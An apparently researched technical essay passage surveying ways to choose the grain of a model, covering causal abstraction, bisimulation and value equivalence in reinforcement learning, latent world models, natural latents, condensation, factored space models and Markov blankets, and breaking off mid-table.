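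Leaving a variable out of a model assumes that it makes no difference, and only disturbing that variable tests the assumption. Such tests are directly relevant to where a model's boundary should be, but the evidence is still thin. Only two of the ten main systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have any left-out variables, so most of the evidence comes from the two faults in the first rows of the table. Méloux and colleagues also designed the faults and the metric that detected all of them. In the experiment with the state that never occurs naturally, disturbing the left-out variables raised the valid explanation's error, which made the broken explanation harder to distinguish from it.

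If the prey's food supply never changes, a model that omits it gives the right answers. The full CAE rules out that model because the food supply could change. Disturbing every omitted variable will lead to a very large model, so someone has to decide which changes are worth preparing for.

For most systems, only about 30 random interventions were needed to tell a valid explanation from a broken one. Méloux and colleagues also studied a network that ranks the items in a list, using a broken explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Detecting that fault reliably took about 2.5 interventions per list item. The number of interventions needed depended on how rarely the fault appeared, not on the size of the network.

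### Many valid models

Once the detailed model, the map and the list of interventions are fixed, causal abstraction gives a definite answer to whether the coarse model is valid. Effective information doesn't, since it can give its highest score to an ambiguous grouping. But Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a low CAE does not show that the map is sensible, because someone could make a map complicated enough to pass.

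Even with sensible maps, several models are usually valid. In the election, a campaign manager could keep all 99 votes, the totals for the three groups, or only the winner, and each model would correctly predict the effects of the advertisements. A longer list of interventions rules out more of the coarse models but never the detailed one. The commuting equation also doesn't favour the group totals over the winner, although a manager deciding which group to target needs the totals and someone betting on the result needs only the winner.

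## The view that the task decides what to keep

A campaign manager and a person betting on the result need different models of the same election. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act from rewards, conclude from cases like this that a model has no right grain until someone says what it is for. Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. Abel (2019) gives the example of throwing a glass in *Abstraction and RL*. Nobody can predict where the shards will land, but a person deciding whether to throw the glass doesn't need to know.

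Konidaris (2019) argues that a generally intelligent agent needs rich senses and many possible movements to handle a wide range of problems, but can feasibly solve many of them only in a simpler formulation suited to each problem. Konidaris concludes that such an agent must be able to form abstractions for particular tasks.

The best grain also depends on the amount of data. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh point out that a finer grouping of states approximates the environment better, but a coarser one has fewer quantities to estimate. Even for a single task, the best grain can therefore become finer as data accumulate.

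### Groupings that preserve good decisions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which is like the partially observable process described earlier except that the agent sees the whole state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

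A bisimulation is a grouping in which any two states s and s′ from the same group satisfy, for every action a and every group G,

reward(s, a) = reward(s′, a)

P(next state in G | s, a) = P(next state in G | s′, a)

The second condition is strong lumpability, applied to each action separately. The first ties the grouping to a task.

Boiler 1 from the discussion of lumpability has a 0.2 chance of firing at the next step if nobody touches it, whether it is idle or on standby. Suppose it also has a start button, which makes it fire with probability 0.9 from either state, and an agent earns one point for every step in which the boiler is firing. The groups "off" (idle or standby) and "firing" are then a bisimulation. Now suppose the boiler burns a little gas on standby, and the agent loses a tenth of a point for it. The rewards for idle and standby now differ, so the model must keep them apart,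 even though the transition probabilities have not changed.

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put bisimulation in a series with four looser groupings. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one guarantees, both for planning with the coarse model and for Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience. From fine to coarse:

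| What the states in a group share | Is the coarse model's best policy also best in the full one? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
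| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Two states can have the same values without being bisimilar. One might lead to a guaranteed reward of 5, and the other to a coin toss for 10 or nothing. If the agent has no more decisions to make, every policy gives both states the same value, but they lead to different groups of states. Two states can also have the same best action, with the same value, but different values for other actions. For example, heating might be worth 8 in both, while waiting is worth 2 in one and 5 in the other.

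A grouping can preserve every best action and still lose information the agent needs to work out what those actions are, which explains the last row of the table. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where each road leads to a different depot. The best action at either depot is to unload, but unloading pays 10 on the left and 1 on the right, and the left road costs 1 more to drive. Going left is therefore better by 8. If the model merges the depots because they have the same best action, both roads lead to the same group, and a planner will choose the right road because it is cheaper.

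Walsh and colleagues compare three of the groupings in a grid world whose state includes the agent's position, a colour and a counter. The agent can waste a step by raising the colour or the counter, and the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, each square of the grid has 10,000 states. A model that preserves all action values under the best policy has to keep the colour, which leaves 100 states per square. A model that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the position, which leaves one. A model that preserves only the best action also drops one of the two position coordinates, and planning with it gives a worse policy.

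Some of these groupings fail Shalizi and Moore's test for a good level of description, because the grouped process need not be Markov. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that such groupings can sometimes still guarantee near-optimal action, and that dropping the Markov requirement lets a modeller merge many more states. A description can therefore be good enough to act on even if it is a poor basis for predicting its own future states.

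### Models that are right only about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole models instead of groupings. Many planning methods use a model only to compute Bellman updates. An update takes an estimate v of how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

(T_π v)(s) = E[reward + γ v(next state)]

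Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy π and function v in those sets. A planner that uses only these updates will reach the same results with either model.

Suppose that a room will certainly be at 20 degrees in an hour, but a model gives equal chances to 19 and 21. If v is the temperature, the average is 20 either way, so the model is value equivalent to the truth. Now add a second function, discomfort, equal to the square of the distance from 20 degrees. Its true average is 0, but the model gives 1. To be value equivalent for both functions, a model must get the spread of temperatures right as well as the average. Adding a cubic function would require it to get the skew right too. If the temperature can take only ten values, matching the averages of its first nine powers is enough to rule out every model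 but the true one.

Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of value-equivalent models, and that only the true model remains when all policies and all functions are included. They also give an upper bound on the remaining degrees of freedom. For example, a model with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities. With two policies that take different actions in every state, the bound falls to 100 with five independent functions and to zero with ten.

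They also tested whether value equivalence makes better use of a small model. On tasks such as crossing four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart, they trained some models for value equivalence and others to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible. The value-equivalent models mostly led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, is the best-known system of this type. DeepMind trained MuZero's model to predict rewards, values and the program's own moves, but not the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a deliberate misspecification that is correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

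In practice, MuZero's model is not fully correct about value either. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three games. The models' errors in predicting reward grew with the number of steps ahead, even for the agents' own policies, and were larger for sequences of actions the agents seldom took. MuZero normally searches first among moves it has learned to favour. When He and colleagues removed this preference, planning with the learned model worked to some degree in the pole-balancing game Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The preference had kept the search close to familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. This fits the theory, because MuZero's training data cover only the policies it has already followed, and a model that is right for a small set of policies can be wrong for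 others.

### How long a step should last

The task affects temporal grain as well. An option is a multi-step action, such as "walk to the kitchen". It consists of a policy, a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. For an option that lasts k steps, a planner can use the update

E[reward along the way + γᵏ v(final state)]

The model therefore has to predict where the option ends, how long it takes and what reward it collects, but not each stride.

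Options skip over the details of an agent's own movements, but they don't cover outside processes, such as a kettle that goes on heating while the agent does something else. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds models that also abstract the timing of these processes. Each process in such a model has conditions for starting and continuing, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay before the effect. A robot that has switched on the kettle can plan to chop vegetables until the water boils. The planner jumps from one change in the abstract state to the next, so three minutes of heating can take one step instead of the 5,400 that a frame-by-frame model would need at 30 frames a second.

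The abstract state is a list of yes-or-no facts about objects, such as whether a jug is full. A language model proposes short programs that check these facts, and a search selects those that best explain the robot's observations. The robot starts with one or two demonstrations and learns more when its plans fail, for instance when it spills water. In five simulated tabletop environments, the learned models outperformed a range of baselines and worked on new tasks with more objects. Liang and colleagues supplied skills such as picking up and placing objects, so the robot did not have to learn these. They say that the right abstraction depends on future tasks, and that tasks which need more detailed states will generally need more detailed timing.

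### Predicting features instead of pixels

A model that predicts every pixel spends much of its capacity on details that no task requires. In the joint-embedding approach, an encoder h turns each observation x into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and the model f predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. Training reduces the error

‖f(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

This favours an encoder that leaves out whatever is unpredictable, such as the positions of the shards. But the error would also be zero if the encoder gave every observation the same latent state, which researchers call collapse. Designers prevent collapse by adding training terms, which also help determine the grain. Some terms train the model to reconstruct the image or predict rewards, and others regularise the latent states.

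Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three current designs. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and predicts rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing images. LeWM, the joint-embedding model, does neither. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if its latent state preserves the whole physical state and the model passes a test like Israeli and Goldenfeld's for cellular automata, with the encoder as the projection.

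None of the three models predicted motion faithfully, even though the test systems were as simple as a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a basic jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. With camera images as input, predictions for the pole and cart diverged from the real motion within 0.6 seconds, partly because the models estimated velocities poorly. LeWM has to plan with its predictions, which were too inaccurate for it to do well.

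If the task decides what to keep, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may not have failed, since they did what their designers trained them to do. The consistency score is also very strict. In a control experiment with perfect dynamics and a slightly noisy encoder, it collapsed even though the reward could stay high. Still, the results show that a high reward is poor evidence that the same model would work for a different purpose.

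### A new model for each question

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should build a model for each query. A query specifies an action, a task and a standard of correctness, and the right model is the simplest one that preserves the distinctions relevant to the answer. A robot pouring a liquid needs to represent the liquid's volume and perhaps its viscosity, while a robot crossing a room may need to represent only its own position and the free space around it.

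Their evidence comes from simulated scenes that look almost the same but behave differently. In one, a robot arm pushes a free-standing wall along the same horizontal path at different heights, and the height affects whether the wall tends to slide or tip over. In another, the liquid in a glass may be as thin as water or as thick as honey, and the robot may have to keep the glass tilted for longer if the liquid is thick. Vision-language models, video generators and a joint-embedding model all failed on tests of this kind, though their predictions or plans often looked plausible. Thorpe and colleagues argue that more video will not necessarily help, because several physical systems can fit the same images but respond differently to an action.

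They acknowledge that choosing the abstraction automatically is the central open problem. They propose a separate component, an "orchestrator", that selects variables and equations from a library. But identifying which distinctions would change an answer already requires some knowledge of how the world works, at a grain that somebody has to choose. The orchestrator could keep any variable whose relevance is uncertain, but this would leave more to estimate and check.

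### When the reward changes or is wrong

Suppose a heating controller's reward depends only on room temperature, and something blocks the boiler's flue. The boiler heats the room as well as before, but carbon monoxide builds up. The blocked-flue and clear-flue states have the same rewards and the same probabilities for all later temperatures, so the coarsest bisimulation merges them. If the owner later adds a penalty for carbon monoxide, the model can't help the controller avoid the gas.

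The missing distinction, between a room with gas and one without, would also have revealed the mistake in the reward. Anyone who uses the model to check whether a plan is safe will get the same prediction, a warm room, in both cases. If the reward never varies, the coarsest bisimulation puts every state in one group.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports a related failure in a robot that learns its reward by comparing demonstrations with its own behaviour. When errors in reward and value also trained the robot's encoder, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs. While it was collapsed, the learned reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the total number of successes fell by more than half. Five runs of one system are weak evidence, but they show how a reward and a representation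 can degrade each other.

Changing a correct reward can cause trouble too. According to *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), when the reward changes in one part of an environment, MuZero's training targets for the values of states elsewhere stay the same. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, offer a partial remedy. Their model predicts reward from only a few symbolic variables but reconstructs observations from the whole latent state. It can adapt to a new reward without further experience, provided the new reward depends on the same symbols. This would help with carbon monoxide only if someone had already included a symbol for it.

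### Many tasks, one model

These failures involve agents with a single narrow task. A defender of the view can reply that an agent with many tasks has to keep whatever any of them requires. Walsh and colleagues wrote an algorithm that keeps a variable for future tasks if it mattered in any earlier one. One earlier task that penalized carbon monoxide would be enough to keep the gas in the model. The results of Grimm and colleagues also support this reply, since each new policy or function can only narrow the choice of models.

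Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and with fixed transition probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

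√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of bets. For example, suppose someone asks it to leave boiler 1 alone 100 times when the boiler is on standby. With its first action, the agent bets either that the boiler will fire at the next step on at most k of those occasions, or that it will do so on more than k. The true chance is 0.2, so a competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 30. The value of k at which it switches, near 20, reveals the probability. This works even if the agent's designers never gave it an explicit model.

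With δ = 0.1, the largest possible error for this probability is 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.019 at depth 1,001. The agent can still miss rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited foresight or a non-zero failure rate may not need to learn such transitions at all. An agent could therefore be competent by this standard and still know nothing about a fault light that comes on once in a million readings.

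Short-sighted agents don't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to reach every goal immediately after its first action, even perfect choices place no limits on the individual transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is more likely to work. For example, pressing the start button is the better way to get a boiler firing whether the chances are 0.9 with the button and 0.2 without it, or 0.09 and 0.02.

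Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals however much it was trained, which violated the theorem's assumption. The models the researchers extracted still had low average errors, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The result shows that someone can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not show that the agent plans with one.

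Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. But the extension still needs goals that refer to the true underlying states. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For instance, an agent whose goals are all about the light on boiler 1 never has to distinguish idle from standby. The theorem requires a model that is accurate about the states that the goals refer to, and someone still has to choose those goals, so competent agents need not all arrive at the same grain.

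Even an agent that can achieve every goal in one environment may lack knowledge it would need in another. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change at the same moment, one of which causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly from their joint probabilities without knowing which is the cause, but it would need to know this to adapt to an environment where one of them works differently.

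*World Action Planner* (2026) finds that a robot does better with a world model than by imitating experts when it has many tasks in one compactly described workspace, while imitation is better for a few tasks in a large state space. The world model's advantage depends on being able to score any task's reward at planning time. In that system, a vision-language model scores each predicted attempt from its final image, so it could not penalise a colourless gas that leaves no trace in the image, even if the world model had a variable for it.

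## The view that a good variable is one other observers would also find

Suppose two engineers, Alice and Bob, have each modelled the same heating system. Their models give the same probabilities for every sensor reading but explain the readings with different latent variables, which a model infers and nobody observes directly. Alice's model has a variable for whether a valve is stuck, while Bob's has a dozen unnamed numbers. Because the forecasts are identical, we can't use them to tell whose variables are better. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known the general problem that theories can make all the same predictions and have quite different internal structures.

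In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out the value of hers.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theory starts by dividing the observables into parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

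- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine the latent.

For example, someone picks either two red dice or two blue dice at random and rolls them. Each part of the data is one die, with its colour and number. The colour is a natural latent because it is visible on each die and the numbers are independent once the colour is known. The sum of the two numbers is not a natural latent because it can't be determined from either die alone.

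Real cases rarely meet the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly, so the theory also measures how far a latent falls short of each. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the parts given the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in the latent given one part, using whichever part leaves more.

### Why Bob's latent must contain Alice's

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, meaning that it explains all the dependence between the parts. Given Bob's latent, anything computed from the first die is then independent of anything computed from the second. Alice can compute the colour from either die, so given Bob's latent, the colour is independent of itself. This is only possible if the colour no longer varies, so Bob's latent must determine it.

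The argument also works with errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using entropy. With A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's, it comes down to

H[A | B] = H[A | X₁, B] + I[A; X₁ | B]

The first term is at most the redundancy error ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines A. The second term is what X₁ reveals about A to someone who already knows B. Since X₂ also nearly determines A, this can exceed what X₁ reveals about X₂ by at most ε_red. And given B, X₁ reveals at most the mediation error ε_med about X₂. Altogether,

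H[A | B] ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

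This converse depends on allowing Bob to treat half of the raw data as a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell claim their result only without further constraints. If Alice knew that Bob's latents were compact, a weaker condition might be enough.

The guarantee also covers information but not concepts. If Bob's latent is a complete record of both dice, it determines the colour, but Bob may have no separate variable for colour. The two latents determine each other only when both are natural. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to arrive at natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. The first property is useful to a system with little room to store information, and the second to one that must cope with missing inputs. Experiments must determine whether trained networks converge in this way.

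### Two batches of coin tosses

The two bags of coins from the introduction to mutual information, one biased nine to one towards heads and the other nine to one towards tails, make a simple test. Someone picks a bag and tosses two batches of coins from it. The batches are independent given the bag, so the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error depends on the size of the batches:

| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the bag after seeing one batch |
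|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits |

With ten tosses in each batch, any latent that makes the batches independent leaves at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the bag.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, a single coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is only 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of n tosses estimates the bias to within roughly 1/√n, so the range of coins for which the majority is in doubt shrinks at that rate, and the average uncertainty shrinks with it. The uncertainty is about 0.18 bits for batches of 100 tosses and 0.018 bits for batches of 10,000.

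Yet the winner is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Two batches of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits of information, and which side won accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias accounts for all 3.9 but fails redundancy, since no batch reveals it exactly. However long the batches are, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first provides, though this is a smaller share of the total for longer batches. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent because each half of 1,000 rolls gives about the same estimate. The estimates are close, but the error in bits stays well above zero.

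### Noisy latents and definite ones

The exact bias fares better under a weaker definition. A latent is a *stochastic* natural latent if it satisfies mediation and if, once either part is known, the other adds no information about the latent. Neither part has to determine the latent, whereas each must for the stricter kind, called *deterministic*. For example, a stochastic natural latent could combine the colour of the dice with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Neither die reveals the toss, but once one die is known, the other adds no information about the colour or the toss.

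Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because you look for three variables where knowing any one makes the other two independent. Deterministic natural latents give a better guarantee of translation. It would therefore be useful to know that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, so does an exact deterministic one. For the approximate case, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offered a proof. In a reader's example there, room temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, either one shows which side of that temperature the room is on, but not the exact temperature. The deterministic latent underlying the stochastic one is whether the room is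 above or below that temperature.

The proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), report finding a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours of working through it. In August 2026 Lorell, with the help of language models, produced a new proof that a computer has checked. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent satisfies

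sum of its errors ≤ C × sum of the errors of any stochastic latent

with C = 1,771. Others have since lowered the constant to 96, shown that it can't be below 1.948, and extended the result to more than two observables.

Even with C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits only if the stochastic errors total about 0.001 bits or less. For the coin with an unknown bias, they total about one bit, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the deterministic latent.

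### Summaries that survive in many places

For choosing grain, the theory favours facts that someone could learn in any of several places. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a gas in equilibrium. Chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent given the temperature, and each chunk gives a very good estimate of it. A cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, whose energies determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. A single atom reveals almost nothing about the temperature, so the chunks have to be large.

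The parts can also be moments in time. If some feature of a Markov process almost never changes over T steps, while everything else about the state becomes thoroughly mixed, that feature is an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state T steps later. In the network of tightly linked communities that Rosas and colleagues describe, the walker's community would be such a latent if T is long enough to randomize the walker's position within the community but too short for the walker to leave. Over a much longer period, the walker's starting community no longer predicts its later one, and the latent is a coarser variable, or there is none.

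Statistical physicists keep variables similar to natural latents when they look for information about a distant environment. Koch-Janusz and Ringel rank variables by how much of that information they carry, but a natural latent has to be recoverable from every part. So if only one sensor can detect a boiler's fault light, no natural latent shared by all the sensors includes the light, however much damage the fault could do, unless the other sensors' readings also reveal the fault.

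### The division into parts

Everything so far takes the parts as given. Suppose a sensor in each of two rooms records, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, whether the room's window is open and whether the sun is shining. The windows stay as they are all day, the sun is the same for both rooms, and all four facts (two windows, two times of day) are independent. There are two obvious ways to split the four readings:

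- Split by room, the natural latent is the weather in the morning and afternoon. Each room's sensor reveals it, and it is all that the rooms have in common.
- Split by time, the natural latent is the state of the two windows. Each time of day reveals it, and it is all that the times have in common.

Both latents are exact, and they share no information. Two observers with the same data and predictions could therefore choose completely different variables if one compares rooms and the other compares times. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers agree on a division, but the theory has no rule for choosing one.

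The size of the parts also matters. Nobody can learn a die's bias from one roll, so treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 parts gives a very poor bound on the error. Splitting them into two halves gives a much better bound, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. A modeller who can regroup the data can often make a latent look more natural. That freedom helps in finding structure, but it weakens the claim that the structure would be obvious to everyone.

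### Information that no part has alone

Some variables fail the redundancy condition under most divisions. Suppose a control centre encrypts a one-bit command to a valve by combining it with a random key. The encrypted message and the key together determine the command, but each alone looks like a coin toss. If the command was equally likely to be "open" or "close", the message and the key are independent, so the only natural variable between them is a constant.

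A defender can reply that if the valve moves as commanded, its position reveals the command, which is then a natural latent between the valve and the pair of message and key. This works only for a modeller who already knows to treat the message and key as one part.

Everyday concepts raise a milder version of the problem, because no single pixel of a photograph shows that it contains a dog. One proposal requires only that a latent be recoverable when any one part is missing. That seems too lenient, since people can still recognise a dog with far more than one pixel missing. The right condition between recovery from any single part and recovery from all but one is still an open question.

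The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also a strong one. If Bob allows for a third bag that contains fair coins, Alice's two-valued "bag" variable need not be a function of his latent. Alice and Bob only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, though. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but small disagreements in prediction can sometimes break it. A version of the theory based on the length of computer programs, instead of probabilities, is less sensitive to such disagreements. They matter most when one observer predicts much better than the other, as a powerful AI system might.

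### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about finding a whole system of latents at once. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks, so information that bears on several questions should have its own notebook, tagged with each of them.

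*Elementary condensation* (2026) has an example with three words. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The table compares the bits a clerk has to read with the least that could answer the question:

| Where the topic is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
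| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Under words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Once, under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. The topic is also a natural latent of the three words. In general, perfect condensation requires every latent to be recoverable from any one of the observables it contributes to. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations match, in that each latent, together with the more widely shared latents above it, contains the same information in both. Nearly perfect condensations match more loosely.

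The readings from the two rooms show condensation's advantage over a single natural latent. Condensation assigns each window a notebook tagged with that room's two readings, and each spell of weather a notebook tagged with the two readings taken at that time. Every question can then be answered with the minimum amount of reading, so the observer doesn't have to choose between comparing rooms and comparing times. The observer still chooses the list of readings, and as Demski notes, splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

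Information held jointly causes trouble here too. Take two fair coins and a light that comes on when they match. Any two of these determine the third, so the three together contain 2 bits. But no two of them share any information, so putting anything in a common notebook would force the clerk to retrieve more bits for some question. With one notebook each, the clerk must retrieve 3 bits for a visitor who asks about all three. Demski also objects that the theory ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and finds its model of retrieval artificial.

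In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) relaxes the requirement that each latent be recoverable from a single observation. In one example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of a few dice. No single observation reveals a die's bias, but a large enough set of observations does. Eisenstat expects the latents to be essentially unique as long as no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations.

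This view is harder to apply to systems with structure at every scale. One observer could summarise a random walk by its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another could divide the path at different points. Eisenstat finds that a few of one observer's variables are enough to estimate each of the other's with reasonable confidence, but the variables do not match one to one. Eisenstat leaves open whether the same analysis extends to the Ising model near its critical point, where large regions of aligned spins contain smaller islands of the same shape. Observers of such a system might agree about the information at a given scale without agreeing on a set of variables.

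*Elementary condensation* reports early experiments that score features extracted from small language models by how many bits they save. On artificial data with known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the possible saving. It did worse than principal component analysis when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because it split that one choice into many yes-or-no features. These experiments test the score but not the central prediction that two representations with good scores will contain the same concepts.

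### Fine and coarse variables in one model

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different obstacle. An ordinary causal graph that includes both a coarse variable and the fine variables that determine it cannot represent exactly the right independences. Suppose a display shows the average temperature of a building's zones, with some noise. Given the average, the zone temperatures give no more information about the display. Given the zone temperatures, the average gives no more information either, because they already determine it. Under the rules for reading independence from a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the display is independent of both the average and the zone temperatures, which is false.

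A factored space model replaces the graph with a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable, fine or coarse, is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities, and they prove a similar result for conditional independence.

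Structural independence excludes cases where variables are independent only because the probabilities happen to take particular values. If two coins are fair, the first toss is independent of whether the tosses match. But if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a match has probability 0.51 after a head and 0.49 after a tail. The first toss and the match are not structurally independent even when both coins are fair, because they share a factor. The mediation condition for natural latents does not exclude such coincidences, so a latent can qualify because of the exact probabilities and stop qualifying after a slight change in one of them.

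Garrabrant and colleagues also use histories to order variables, so that one comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If each zone's temperature has a factor of its own, every zone temperature comes before the average. Here the zone temperatures and the average are variables in the same model, whereas causal abstraction needs two models and a map between them to relate the zones to the average.

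The framework does not determine which of these variables are worth keeping, and the observations may fit several sets of factors. A model with just one factor can fit any set of probabilities, but in that model no two non-constant variables are structurally independent.

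## The view that boundaries exist in the world as Markov blankets

Most of the criteria so far help to choose variables once somebody has decided where the system ends. Chanfreut and colleagues put a building's walls outside their model, Lin and colleagues put them inside, and both choices were reasonable. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues think that where a system ends is often a fact about the world, because anything that persists has a boundary that statistically separates its inside from its outside. They call this boundary a Markov blanket, a term from work on probabilistic graphs.

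### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for graphs without loops, where arrows show which variables depend directly on which. A set of variables is a Markov blanket if the variables inside it are conditionally independent of those outside, given the set. This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with variables from the graph in place of a latent. In a graph without loops, a simple rule finds such a set. As Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, explain, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (those it has arrows into) and its children's other parents. Take a small model of a heated room:

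- boiler → radiator → room temperature ← outdoor temperature
- room temperature → thermometer reading ← sunlight on the thermometer
- thermometer reading → phone display

The Markov blanket of the room temperature contains the radiator, the outdoor temperature, the thermometer reading and the sunlight. Someone who knows these four learns nothing more about the room temperature from the boiler or the phone.

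The sunlight belongs in the blanket even though it doesn't affect the room in this model. If the thermometer reads 25 degrees, learning that the sun is shining on it makes a cooler room more likely. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and knowing its value can make the causes dependent even if they were independent before.

### Friston's extension

Friston applies the idea to things that persist while they change. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, give a clear version. They divide the world into four parts, each with its own rule of change:

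| Part | What directly affects it, apart from noise | In a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The room |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The temperature sensor |
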